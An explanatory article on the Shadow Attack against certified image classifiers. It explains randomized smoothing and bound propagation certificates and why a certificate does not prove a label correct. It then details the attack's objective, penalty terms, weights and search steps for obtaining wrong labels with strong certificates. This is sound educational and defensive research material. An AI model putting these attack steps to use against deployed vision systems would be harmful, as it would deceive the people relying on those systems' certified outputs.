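# Shadow attacks: how certified image classifiers give robustness certificates to wrong labels

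## What does a certified classifier promise, and about which input?

Certified classifiers are image classifiers that can supply a mathematical proof that small changes to an image would not change its label. The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), alters an image so that such a classifier gives it a wrong label and a valid proof that small further changes would not change that label. The attack relies on a difference between what the proof establishes and what a user is likely to infer from it.

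### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An image classifier takes an image as a long list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well but do badly on images that someone has deliberately altered. An attacker with access to the network can work out which pixel values to change, and in which direction, to make it return a wrong label, using much the same gradient calculations that trained it. The necessary change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

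Two measures of a "slight" change are in common use. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value, however many others change too. Both usually apply to pixel values on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), instead of the steps from 0 to 255 in which computers store them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 change of 1.0 can move one pixel by the full 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,000 numbers of an ImageNet photograph, the same 1.0 comes to about two thirds of one step. The two norms can also give very different sizes for the same change. Brightening the whole photograph by ten steps has an L-infinity size of only 0.04 but an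 L2 size of about 15, though a viewer sees the same photograph, slightly brighter.

Work on defences normally assumes that the attacker has a budget, the largest change allowed in one of these norms. The early defences were heuristic. The most successful of them, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and adds them to the training data. Stronger attacks later broke many heuristic defences. Cohen and colleagues observe that even when such a defence has held, we can say only that a particular attack failed to find an adversarial example. Certified classifiers are an attempt to end this cycle of new defences and stronger attacks by proving robustness.

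### What the certificate covers

A certified classifier returns a label for the image it receives and, when it can, a certificate: a proof that it would return the same label for every image within a stated distance of that one. If F is the classifier, x the image it received and r the certified radius, the certificate establishes that

F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < r.

The images x′ that meet the condition form a ball centred on x. The right-hand side is F(x), the classifier's own answer. The formula doesn't require this answer to be correct, and it places no condition on x, which may be an untouched photograph, an altered one or random static.

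Descriptions of these methods often call the certified radius a distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that this is correct only when someone already knows the true class of x, which academic experiments usually assume but a deployed system cannot. They describe a certificate more carefully, as a bound on the distance to the nearest example that changes the class.

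A certificate is also sound but not complete, in the terms used by *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). A certificate proves that the label is constant throughout the ball, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a nearby image has a different label. The method may have been too weak to prove that the label is constant.

### Randomized smoothing

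Randomized smoothing produces certificates in the L2 norm. Two earlier groups had proposed it with smaller provable radii. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest radius the method can justify, and Ghiasi and colleagues later attacked that version.

The method starts from any classifier at all, the base classifier f. To label an image x, one makes many copies of it, adds independent random noise to every pixel value of each copy, and runs f on them all. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever label f is most likely to return under this noise:

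g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so the base classifier f may remain as fragile as before. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the full range of pixel values, and a network trained only on clean photographs may not classify such noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images.

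A small change to x can change the vote shares only slightly, because the noisy copies of two nearby images come from distributions that largely overlap. The radius formula quantifies this. Suppose that f gives label A to at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above one half, and an attacker then adds a change δ to x. The distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ too, and some copies may no longer receive label A. How many depends on f, but only p is known about f, so Cohen and colleagues look for the worst f consistent with p. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, shows that this f divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and returns A on the side containing x and another label on the side δ points towards.

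For such an f only distance along δ matters, and the problem shrinks to a single bell curve. The boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. As long as the shift is shorter than the distance to the boundary, more than half of the cloud stays on A's side and A still wins the vote. Hence

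R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64. A shift of 0.3 is 0.6 standard deviations, and in the worst case about 75% of the noisy copies are still classified as A. A shift of 0.64 reduces this to 50%, so the certificate extends no further.

In the same year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, derived the same radius with a shorter proof. It shows that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. In the example, this value starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it cannot reach zero (an even split) before a distance of 0.64.

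The derivation assumes nothing about f beyond its vote share at x, so smoothing works with networks of any size or design, and the certificate does not take into account how well f classifies. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger one. A larger radius therefore requires a more lopsided vote or more noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifiers label 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

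### The number of copies, and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly when f is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that label, and computes a lower confidence bound on the true share. The probability that this bound is too high is at most α, which they set to 0.001, so the certificate holds with high probability but not certainty. If the bound exceeds one half, CERTIFY returns the label and a radius computed with the bound in place of p. To obtain the bound of 0.9 in the example above, roughly 90,300 of the 100,000 copies would have to receive the label. With only 1,000 copies, about 930 would have to receive it, a larger share, because a smaller sample gives a less precise estimate.

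Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose that all n copies receive the same label. The true share might still fall a little short of 1, and the best available lower bound is α^(1/n), the share at which n votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α. The largest radius that n copies can support is therefore σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 the formula gives:

| Noisy copies (n) | Best lower bound on the share | Largest certified radius |
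|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 1,000 to 100,000 lengthens the certified radius by little more than half. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show this ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 29% of the test images at radius 1.5, and on none of them at radius 2.0.

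To explain the ceiling, they imagine a base classifier that returns the same label for every image. Its label never changes, so its true radius is infinite, but CERTIFY would report 1.91 with these settings. The classifier would be right for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, yet it would get the largest possible certificate on every image.

When the lower bound does not exceed one half, CERTIFY abstains and returns neither label nor radius. This happens when the vote is close, or when the most common label among the first 100 copies is not the smoothed classifier's top label. A companion procedure, PREDICT, needs less computation and returns a label without a radius. It abstains when a statistical test cannot exclude a tie between the top two labels. On ImageNet, at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with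 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so abstention screens out some errors. But only a doubtful vote triggers abstention, so a wrong label can still be returned when the vote is clear. With 10,000 copies, PREDICT reported the smoothed classifier's label on about 99% of the images, and for 30% of all the images that label was wrong.

An attacker can also make PREDICT abstain. A change to the image slightly shorter than the true robust radius may leave the leading label with barely more than half of the vote. The smoothed classifier's label has not changed, but PREDICT will often abstain because the margin is too small for its statistical test.

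### A yes-or-no certificate

Bound propagation, the other family of methods that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked, uses no noise. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed a simple form of it for training in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. This form uses interval arithmetic to carry a range of possible inputs through the network and bound its outputs. The user chooses an L-infinity size ε beforehand, and the method either proves that the label is constant for every change of up to ε or gives no certificate.

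### Scoring a test set and certifying an incoming image

Most published figures about certificates come from running the certification procedure on a test set of photographs with known labels. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of these photographs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at radius r or more. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, and Salman and colleagues raised it to 56%. Here the centre of the ball is a real photograph, and the tester knows what it shows. If the classifier's label is correct and certified, no adversarial example of that photograph exists within the radius, up to the small failure rate α.

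A run-time certificate is instead centred on the image the system receives, whose history is unknown and which may have come from an attacker. In what Zargarbashi and colleagues call the standard use of a certificate, the system applies it to each possibly altered input, accepts the label if the certificate reaches a chosen radius r, and abstains otherwise. If the attacker could move the original image by no more than r, then the original lies within r of the received image, and the classifier would have given it the same label. This inference depends on the attack budget, which has to be assumed because the system has only the received image and cannot measure its distance from the original.

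Computation time has so far been the main obstacle to this use. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and Zargarbashi and colleagues still describe 2,000 model runs per image as typical. Work from 2026 tries to remove this obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote counts, which replaces up to 10,000 noisy evaluations with a single pass and stays within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy that sampling achieves. Its certificate gives the usual guarantee that the smoothed classifier's label is constant in a ball around the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues also reduce the certification step to one pass, by accepting a small average rate of false approvals. They define a false approval as an accepted input whose label differs from the one the classifier would have given the original image. This definition does not depend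 on whether either label is right, and they tune the method on unlabeled images.

The same is true of the older procedures. CERTIFY takes the base classifier, the noise level, the image, two sample sizes and α. Bound propagation takes the network, the image and ε. Neither uses the true label to compute a certificate; in a test-set evaluation, researchers use it only afterwards, to check the predictions. Wrong labels can therefore receive certificates even without an attack. In an ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified 70% of the images at an L2 radius of 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correct, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong label.

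## Why can a certificate not show that an image is close to legitimate data?

If one certificate in five can be for a wrong label when nobody has attacked anything, a certificate is plainly no proof of correctness. Users may still treat it as one by way of an intermediate step: the classifier certified this label, so nobody has tampered with the image, so the label is correct. Written out, the argument runs:

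1. The classifier gives the received image x the label B, with a certificate of radius r.
2. Every image closer to x than r therefore gets the label B.
3. Therefore nobody made x by altering an image that had another label.
4. Therefore x really shows a B.

A certificate means that the classifier gives every image in a ball around the input the same label. It does not rule out tampering, because the attacker may have started from an image outside the ball. Even a guarantee against tampering would not make the label correct, since classifiers also mislabel unaltered photographs.

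The literature sometimes encourages this faulty inference. Ghiasi and colleagues write in their introduction that after a certification check the input is "known not to be" an adversarial example. This is defensible only if "adversarial example" means an image within the certified distance of an original that the classifier labeled differently. They later state that the certificate on an attacked image is still technically correct, and they warn against treating certificates as a sign that a label is right.

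What does follow is a statement with an "or" in it. If x₀ is the original image from which someone made x, then

F(x₀) = F(x) or ‖x − x₀‖ ≥ r.

A certificate of radius r for an image x proves that the classifier gives the original image x₀ the same label, or that x₀ lies at least r away from x, or both. The first is true of an untouched photograph, where x and x₀ are the same image, and the second is true of a successful Shadow Attack, but the certificate does not show which holds. Even when the first is true, the label may be wrong, because x may be a slightly altered copy of a photograph that the classifier already mislabeled.

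### Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap

We can say more when the original has a certificate too. Suppose that the classifier certifies the original x₀ for label A with radius R, and the attacked image x for label B with radius R′. Let D be the distance between the two images. Then

D ≥ R + R′.

To prove this, assume that D is smaller than R + R′, and consider the point z that divides the straight line from x₀ to x in the ratio R to R′:

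z = x₀ + (R / (R + R′)) · (x − x₀).

The distance from z to x₀ is D · R / (R + R′), and the distance from z to x is D · R′ / (R + R′). Because D is less than R + R′, these distances are less than R and R′ respectively, so z lies in both balls. The certificate for the original requires F(z) = A, and the certificate for the attacked image requires F(z) = B. The classifier returns a single label for z, so the assumption must be false.

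The proof works in any norm, as long as both certificates use the same one. In bound propagation, the user fixes one size ε for all images, so two certified images with different labels must differ by more than 2ε. If ε is eight brightness steps out of 255, the attacker has to change at least one pixel value by more than 16 steps.

For a given original, a larger spoofed radius R′ raises the minimum distance the attacker must have moved the image, so a large radius is not evidence that the image is close to legitimate data. Ghiasi and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph with a certified radius of 0.13 and an attacked version of it, wrongly labelled, with a radius of 0.24. If the classifier labelled the original correctly, the two images are at least 0.37 apart in the L2 norm. Spread evenly over all the pixel values of an ImageNet photograph, that distance is only about a quarter of one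 brightness step. The inequality therefore doesn't require a visible change, and the size of real perturbations has to be measured.

Both certificates must also come from the same fixed classifier. Smoothed classifiers with noise levels σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 are different functions, even if they share a base classifier, so a ball certified for one may overlap a differently labelled ball certified for the other. This became a practical problem when researchers began to choose σ separately for each input. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) search for the σ that gives each image the largest radius. An image inside the ball around x then gets its own σ, so the radius computed at x no longer guarantees that image's label.

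Their remedy is to keep a memory of earlier inputs, with their labels and balls. If a new image falls inside a stored ball with another label, the system gives it the stored label. If only the balls overlap, the system shrinks the new one until they no longer meet. They report no such overlap in their experiments, but these used standard image collections, where nobody was trying to produce one. The earlier image takes priority, so an attacked image stored in the memory would pass its wrong label on to later images inside its ball. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) rejects the results of several methods as invalid because they let σ vary without mathematical justification.

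For randomized smoothing, the inequality holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues set the failure rate at 0.001 per certificate, so the chance that at least one of two certificates is false is at most 0.002. Someone who requested 1,000 certificates from independent runs, each with the full 0.001 chance of failure, would get at least one false certificate about 63% of the time. But the Shadow Attack looks for images where a true certificate supports the wrong label, so it does not need a false one.

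### An image made of one number

The simplest case is an "image" made of a single number. Suppose the base classifier labels it A if the number is below 0 and B if it is above 0, and σ is 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary like this one, smoothing changes no labels and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

Suppose the original image is at −0.4. About 78.8% of its noisy copies fall below 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.788) is 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An attacker adds 1.6, which moves the image to 1.2. Now 99.2% of the noisy copies fall above 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.992) is about 2.4, so the certified radius is 1.2.

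| Image | Position | Label | Noisy copies with that label | Certified radius | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.4 | A | 78.8% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attacked, just past the boundary | 0.1 | B | 57.9% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attacked, far past the boundary | 1.2 | B | 99.2% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Genuine B image | 1.2 | B | 99.2% | 1.2 | 0 |

These values are exact. With 100,000 noisy copies, the CERTIFY procedure would typically report about 1.18 instead of 1.2 for both the attacked image and the genuine one. The calculation uses the classifier, the noise level and the number 1.2, but no information about how the image was produced.

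In both attacked rows, the distance moved is exactly the sum of the two radii, which is the minimum that the inequality allows. An attacked image closer to the boundary needs a smaller change but also has a smaller certified radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can use the certificate to reduce the change. Every point within the certified radius of an attacked image has the same wrong label, so the attacker can move back towards the original by slightly less than that radius and keep the label. For example, moving back 1.19 from 1.2 gives 0.01, which is still labelled B but has a certified radius of only 0.01.

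The attacked image and the genuine B image in this example are the same number, so a second number is needed to tell them apart. Suppose this number is 0 in every genuine A image and 5 in every genuine B image, and that a human viewer sees it clearly but the classifier does not use it. The attacked image is now at (1.2, 0) and the genuine B image at (1.2, 5). The classifier's boundary is the vertical line where the first number is 0. Both images lie 1.2 from it, so both have a certified radius of 1.2, even though the attacked image is at least 5 away from every genuine B image. An image at (1.2, 500), far from genuine images of either class, would also have a certified radius of 1.2.

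The radius is thus a lower bound on the distance from x to any image with a different label, but it doesn't limit how far x can be from real data of any label. Cullen and colleagues make the related point in their 2025 paper *Position* that a radius of 2 may cover every sample in a data set, or no clean sample except the one at the centre. Finding out which requires the data as well as the certificate.

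Sampling also caps the certified radius, so images at very different distances beyond the boundary can receive the same certificate. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the maximum radius is 1.91, so one-number images at 3 and at 30 would almost always receive identical certificates.

### What an attack budget restores

The certificate is useful under an assumed attack budget. Suppose that nobody can move an image by more than 1.0, and that the system accepts a label only if the certified radius is greater than 1.0. An attacker who starts from −0.4 can get no further than 0.6, where the radius is only 0.6, so the system rejects the image. If the system receives an image at 1.2, where the radius is 1.2, the original must have been between 0.2 and 2.2, where every image has the label B.

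A budget smaller than the certified radius rules out the second alternative in the "or" statement, so F(x₀) = F(x). The drawback of the guarantee is that the system also rejects unaltered images close to the boundary, such as a genuine B at 0.8.

The conclusion is still about the classifier's label for the original, which may have been wrong. If a genuine A image lay at 0.5, the classifier would label it B before any attack, and an attacker could move it to 1.2 and have it accepted. The conclusion also doesn't rule out tampering, since an attacker may have moved a B image from 0.9 to 1.2 without changing its label. Cullen and colleagues (2025) accept that the label stays constant if the attacker's budget is within the certified distance, but they note that this doesn't show that the label is correct or that no attack took place.

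The guarantee no longer holds if attackers exceed the assumed budget. If the real limit in the example is 2.0, the move from −0.4 to 1.2 succeeds and produces the same certificate as before. The Shadow Attack exploits this by putting no fixed limit on the L2 or L-infinity size of its change.

A budget must also be stated in the certificate's norm or converted to it. The conversion given by Cullen and colleagues (2025) is unfavourable for large images. An L2 radius of r protects against changes of L-infinity size up to r/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet photograph √d is about 388, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity change of about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step. A limit that seems strict in one norm can therefore allow changes well outside a ball certified in the other.

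### Attacked and unattacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues (2025) state in their Theorem 1 that a certificate of size ε at an input x can belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one. The certificate's existence therefore does not by itself indicate whether someone has attacked x. The theorem is only that both cases can occur, so examples are enough to prove it.

The example in the paper is a random version of the constant classifier that Cohen and colleagues imagined. It returns one particular label with probability 0.75, whatever image it receives. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius would be 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34, whether the input was a clean photograph, an attacked one or random static. The example is extreme because no attack could change this classifier's label. The one-number image is closer to the situation that concerns users, because there the classifier responds to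 its input, an attacker has changed the label, and the certificate matches that of a genuine image.

"Intrinsically" is an important qualification. A certificate might still be statistical evidence about tampering, in the way that any observation can be. The odds that an image has been attacked, once we learn that it has a certificate, are

prior odds × P(certificate | attacked) / P(certificate | not attacked).

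If attackers stop as soon as the label changes, their images tend to lie near a decision boundary and will get fewer or smaller certificates. The ratio is then below 1, and a certificate is mildly reassuring. Cullen and colleagues (2025) accept that certified adversarial examples may have smaller radii, but describe this as a heuristic without theoretical backing. Attackers who optimise for the certificate can raise the ratio to 1 or above.

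The same paper goes too far when it says that an adversarial example's certificate "is the distance to the true class". This would be true in the one-number example, where there are two labels and the radius is exact, but it generally fails with a third label. Suppose that numbers above 2 have the label C. The attacked image at 1.2 is 1.2 away from the region of its true class, A, but only 0.8 from the region of C. About 93.7% of its noisy copies now fall between 0 and 2, so the certified radius is about 0.77, which is less than the distance to either region. The original image, at −0.4, is 1.6 away from the attacked one. The more careful description in the paper's introduction allows for the nearest example that changes an attacked image's class to belong to another wrong class.

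### Certified errors without an attacker

Even a user who knew that nobody had tampered with an image could not be sure that its certified label was right. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* separates errors from abstentions in an evaluation that follows Cohen and colleagues' procedure. Its results table doesn't name the dataset, but the accuracies are within about two percentage points of those Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column below shows errors as a share of all labels the classifier returned.

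| Noise level σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong label | Wrong labels among those returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% | 34% |

This procedure gives every returned label a radius above zero, so all the wrong labels in the table have certificates, though some of the radii may be tiny. As the noise grows, abstention rises faster than error but more slowly than accuracy falls. At σ = 1.0, a third of the certified labels are wrong.

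Smoothing can itself create such errors. Suppose the base classifier correctly labels numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 as A and all others as B. At 0, in the middle of the A region, noise with σ = 0.5 leaves only 45% of the copies inside the region. The smoothed classifier therefore labels a genuine A image as B, with 55% of the vote and a radius of 0.06, even though the base classifier labels it correctly. Doubling the noise to σ = 1.0, which allows larger certificates, raises B's share to 76% and the radius to 0.72.

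Moving the image doesn't help, because no other position keeps more of the noisy copies inside the A region. The smoothed classifier therefore returns B for every number, and the true distance to a different label is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that a certified radius can be arbitrarily small even when the label never changes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* describes the same effect in higher dimensions, where it is known as the shrinking phenomenon. As σ increases, regions of limited extent shrink and eventually vanish, and the images in them take the labels of larger neighbouring regions.

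## How does the Shadow Attack make a large change that is hard to notice?

To get a certificate of radius R′ for a wrong label, an attacker must move a correctly labelled image with certified radius R by at least R + R′. Ghiasi and colleagues list three aims for their attack: the attacked image should still look like the original, the certified classifier should give it a wrong label, and that label should come with a strong certificate, which for randomized smoothing means a large radius. Ordinary adversarial examples only have to meet the first two.

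### Why a norm is a poor measure of visibility

The standard way to make adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker chooses a norm and a budget ε and looks for the change δ that solves

maximize L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss fastest. After each step, it projects the change onto the ball of radius ε, according to the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. This means that if the change is larger than ε, PGD replaces it with the nearest change that is not.

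The budget is meant to keep the change invisible. PGD must fail if the budget is smaller than the original image's certified radius. A larger budget can let the attack succeed, but we can then no longer use the norm to tell whether people will notice the change.

For example, suppose we brighten a colour image by adding 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, to every pixel value. A 32 by 32 image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so the L2 norm of the change is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, it is 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. The photograph is seven times as wide, so the norm is seven times as large, although the viewer sees the same slight brightening. Even 2.8 is well above 1.91, the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies.

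Now suppose we add 0.05 to half of the pixels and subtract it from the other half, in a checkerboard pattern. The L2 norm is again 2.8 or 19.4, and the L-infinity norm is still 0.05. But each pixel now differs from its neighbours by an extra 25 brightness steps, which covers the image with an obvious grain. PGD with a budget of 2.8 allows the brightening and the checkerboard equally. In practice, most attacks produce noise-like changes, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019).

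### Earlier attacks that ignored the norm

Several groups had already used large but natural-looking changes to fool classifiers. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out that being close together in a norm is sufficient but not necessary for two images to look alike. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. For each image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, looking for one that the network misclassified. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 93% to 3%, and that of an ImageNet network from 76% to 31%. They also found that making a network robust to small pixel changes does not make it robust to rotations and shifts.

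Shifting an image's colours is another way to make a large change that is hard to notice. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) described each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (how bright it is). They left the value alone and shifted the hue of all pixels by one amount and the saturation by another. Changing each pixel's colour separately would have produced visible noise. Their attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, starting with small changes of saturation, and stops at the first pair that changes the label. This reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. An adversarially trained network, which resists small pixel changes, did hardly better, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

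Brown and colleagues took up the general case in 2018 in a paper called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, list four properties that this paper and a later competition informally give to such examples:

- No norm limits the change.
- People would still give the altered image the label of the original.
- The network labelled the original correctly but gets the altered image wrong.
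- A viewer who sees the altered image by itself does not notice that anyone has modified it.

Nothing on this list concerns certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all earlier work had aimed at inconspicuous images with wrong labels, and none had tried to manipulate the certificate. Their attack mostly changes brightness and preserves the colour balance, which is nearly the opposite of what Hosseini and Poovendran's attack does. It is unrelated to *Adversarial Attack by Shadow* (2022), which uses real shadows to mislead traffic-sign classifiers.

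### The objective

The Shadow Attack has no budget. It puts a price on several kinds of visible change and lets the attacked image move as far as the price allows. For a chosen wrong label B, it looks for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(x + δ, B) + λ_tv · TV(δ) + λ_c · C(δ) + λ_s · Dissim(δ).

(Ghiasi and colleagues reverse the signs and maximize, which is equivalent.) The three λs are fixed weights that set how heavily each kind of change is penalized. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) calls a perturbation a "constraint" perturbation when its size is a condition of the problem, as in PGD, and "optimized" when keeping it small is part of the goal, as in the Shadow Attack.

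The first term, L, is the spoofing loss, which is low when the classifier gives the attacked image the label B and the evidence supports a strong certificate. Against randomized smoothing, L is the average loss over many noisy copies of the attacked image. Against bound propagation, it is the loss used to train the network to produce certificates. The other three terms depend only on δ, not on the original image.

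TV is total variation, which adds up the differences in δ between each pixel and its horizontal and vertical neighbours. It is zero for the uniform brightening and very large for the checkerboard. Ghiasi and colleagues' formula squares the variation at each pixel, so sharp edges add much more to TV than gradual transitions do. A rise of 0.1 in a single jump contributes 0.1² = 0.01, but the same rise spread evenly over 31 steps contributes about 0.0003.

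C penalizes the overall amount of change. Total variation depends only on differences between neighbouring pixels, so adding the same number to every pixel doesn't affect it. Without C, the attack could brighten an image by 0.5, half of the full range, without increasing the total variation penalty. The third penalty wouldn't prevent this either if red, green and blue all rose equally.

The paper describes C as a limit on the change in the mean of each colour channel, but its formula for randomized smoothing averages absolute changes:

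C(δ) = a_R² + a_G² + a_B²,

where a_R is the mean absolute change of the red values, and a_G and a_B are the same for green and blue. The difference matters for the checkerboard. Its positive and negative changes cancel, so the mean of each channel stays where it was, but the mean absolute change is 0.05. C as the formula defines it therefore charges for the checkerboard as much as for the uniform brightening. Against bound propagation, Ghiasi and colleagues simply use the L2 norm of δ as C. Even there the norm has only a price and no upper limit.

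The table compares four changes to a 32 by 32 colour image. Each change is the same in all three colour channels. The ramp darkens the left edge by 0.05, brightens the right edge by 0.05 and changes evenly in between. The patch is a 3 by 3 pixel square that does not touch the border.

| Change | L2 norm | Total variation | Sum of squared differences | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.05 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.0075 |
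| Ramp from −0.05 to +0.05 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 0.03 | 0.0020 |
| Checkerboard of ±0.05 | 2.8 | 595 | 59.5 | 0.0075 |
| Brighten a small patch by 0.5 | 2.6 | 18 | 9.0 | 0.00006 |

The patch would stand out as a bright spot, but C is lowest for it because C averages over the whole image. Plain total variation is only about twice as high for the patch as for the ramp, but squaring the differences raises that ratio to about 300. The penalties therefore favour broad, gradual changes of brightness, which can still have a large L2 norm.

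Dissim, the last term, measures how much the change differs between the colour channels. Raising every red value by 0.05 and lowering every blue value by 0.05, with green left alone, gives the image a warm tint. The total variation of this change is zero and its C is 0.005, lower than for the grey brightening, so without Dissim the attack would penalize tinting the image less than brightening it. Dissim squares the differences between the changes in red and green, red and blue, and green and blue at each pixel, then combines them into one number. That number is zero only if all three colours change by the same amount at every pixel. Such a change makes pixels lighter or darker, much as a soft shadow does.

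The weights determine how much the attack will visibly change the image to get a better certificate. With λ_c at 1.0, the main setting against randomized smoothing, a uniform brightening of 0.05 adds 0.0075 to the sum, and one of 0.5 adds 0.75. The spoofing loss in this setting is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to B. If this probability rises from 50% to 90% on every noisy copy, the loss falls by about 0.59, which outweighs the penalty for a brightening of 0.05 but not for one of 0.5. The attack puts no hard limit on δ, so it makes a larger change if that lowers the spoofing loss by more than it raises the penalties.

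### The search, step by step

The attacker needs full access to the network in order to compute gradients. Against randomized smoothing, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose a wrong label B and start from a randomly perturbed copy of the original image.
2. Make 400 noisy copies of the current attacked image, run the base classifier on them and average the loss for B.
3. Add the three penalties, work out how the total depends on each number in δ, and take a small step that lowers it.
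4. Repeat the second and third steps 300 times.
5. Do all of this again for every other wrong label, and keep the best result.

The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do.

Trying every label takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image, so at 300 steps per label and 400 noisy copies per step, the attack needs about 1.1 million copies. Certifying one image takes about 100,000. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels, which would require about 120 million copies per image. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore tried only ten ImageNet labels, numbered 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. Because they chose these by number rather than by resemblance to the original, a search over all the labels might have found better attacks.

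The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes an implementation with the same default settings: 300 steps, 400 noisy copies, and weights of 0.3 for total variation, 1.0 for C and 0.5 for Dissim. This implementation accepts only one image at a time because the attack needs a lot of memory.

### One channel or three

Ghiasi and colleagues built two versions of the attack. The three-channel version changes red, green and blue separately and uses Dissim to keep the three changes similar. The one-channel version adds a single number per pixel to all three colours, so δ is purely grey and Dissim is always zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, this reduces the search from 3,072 numbers to 1,024.

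The one-channel attack, which only lightens and darkens the image without changing its colour balance, works almost as well as the three-channel attack. Among images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the three-channel attack always found an adversarial example, and the one-channel attack did so for 98.5%. The two versions also obtained similar certified radii on 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, though the three-channel radii were slightly larger. Against bound propagation, Ghiasi and colleagues used only the one-channel version, to save computation.

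### What the ablations tested

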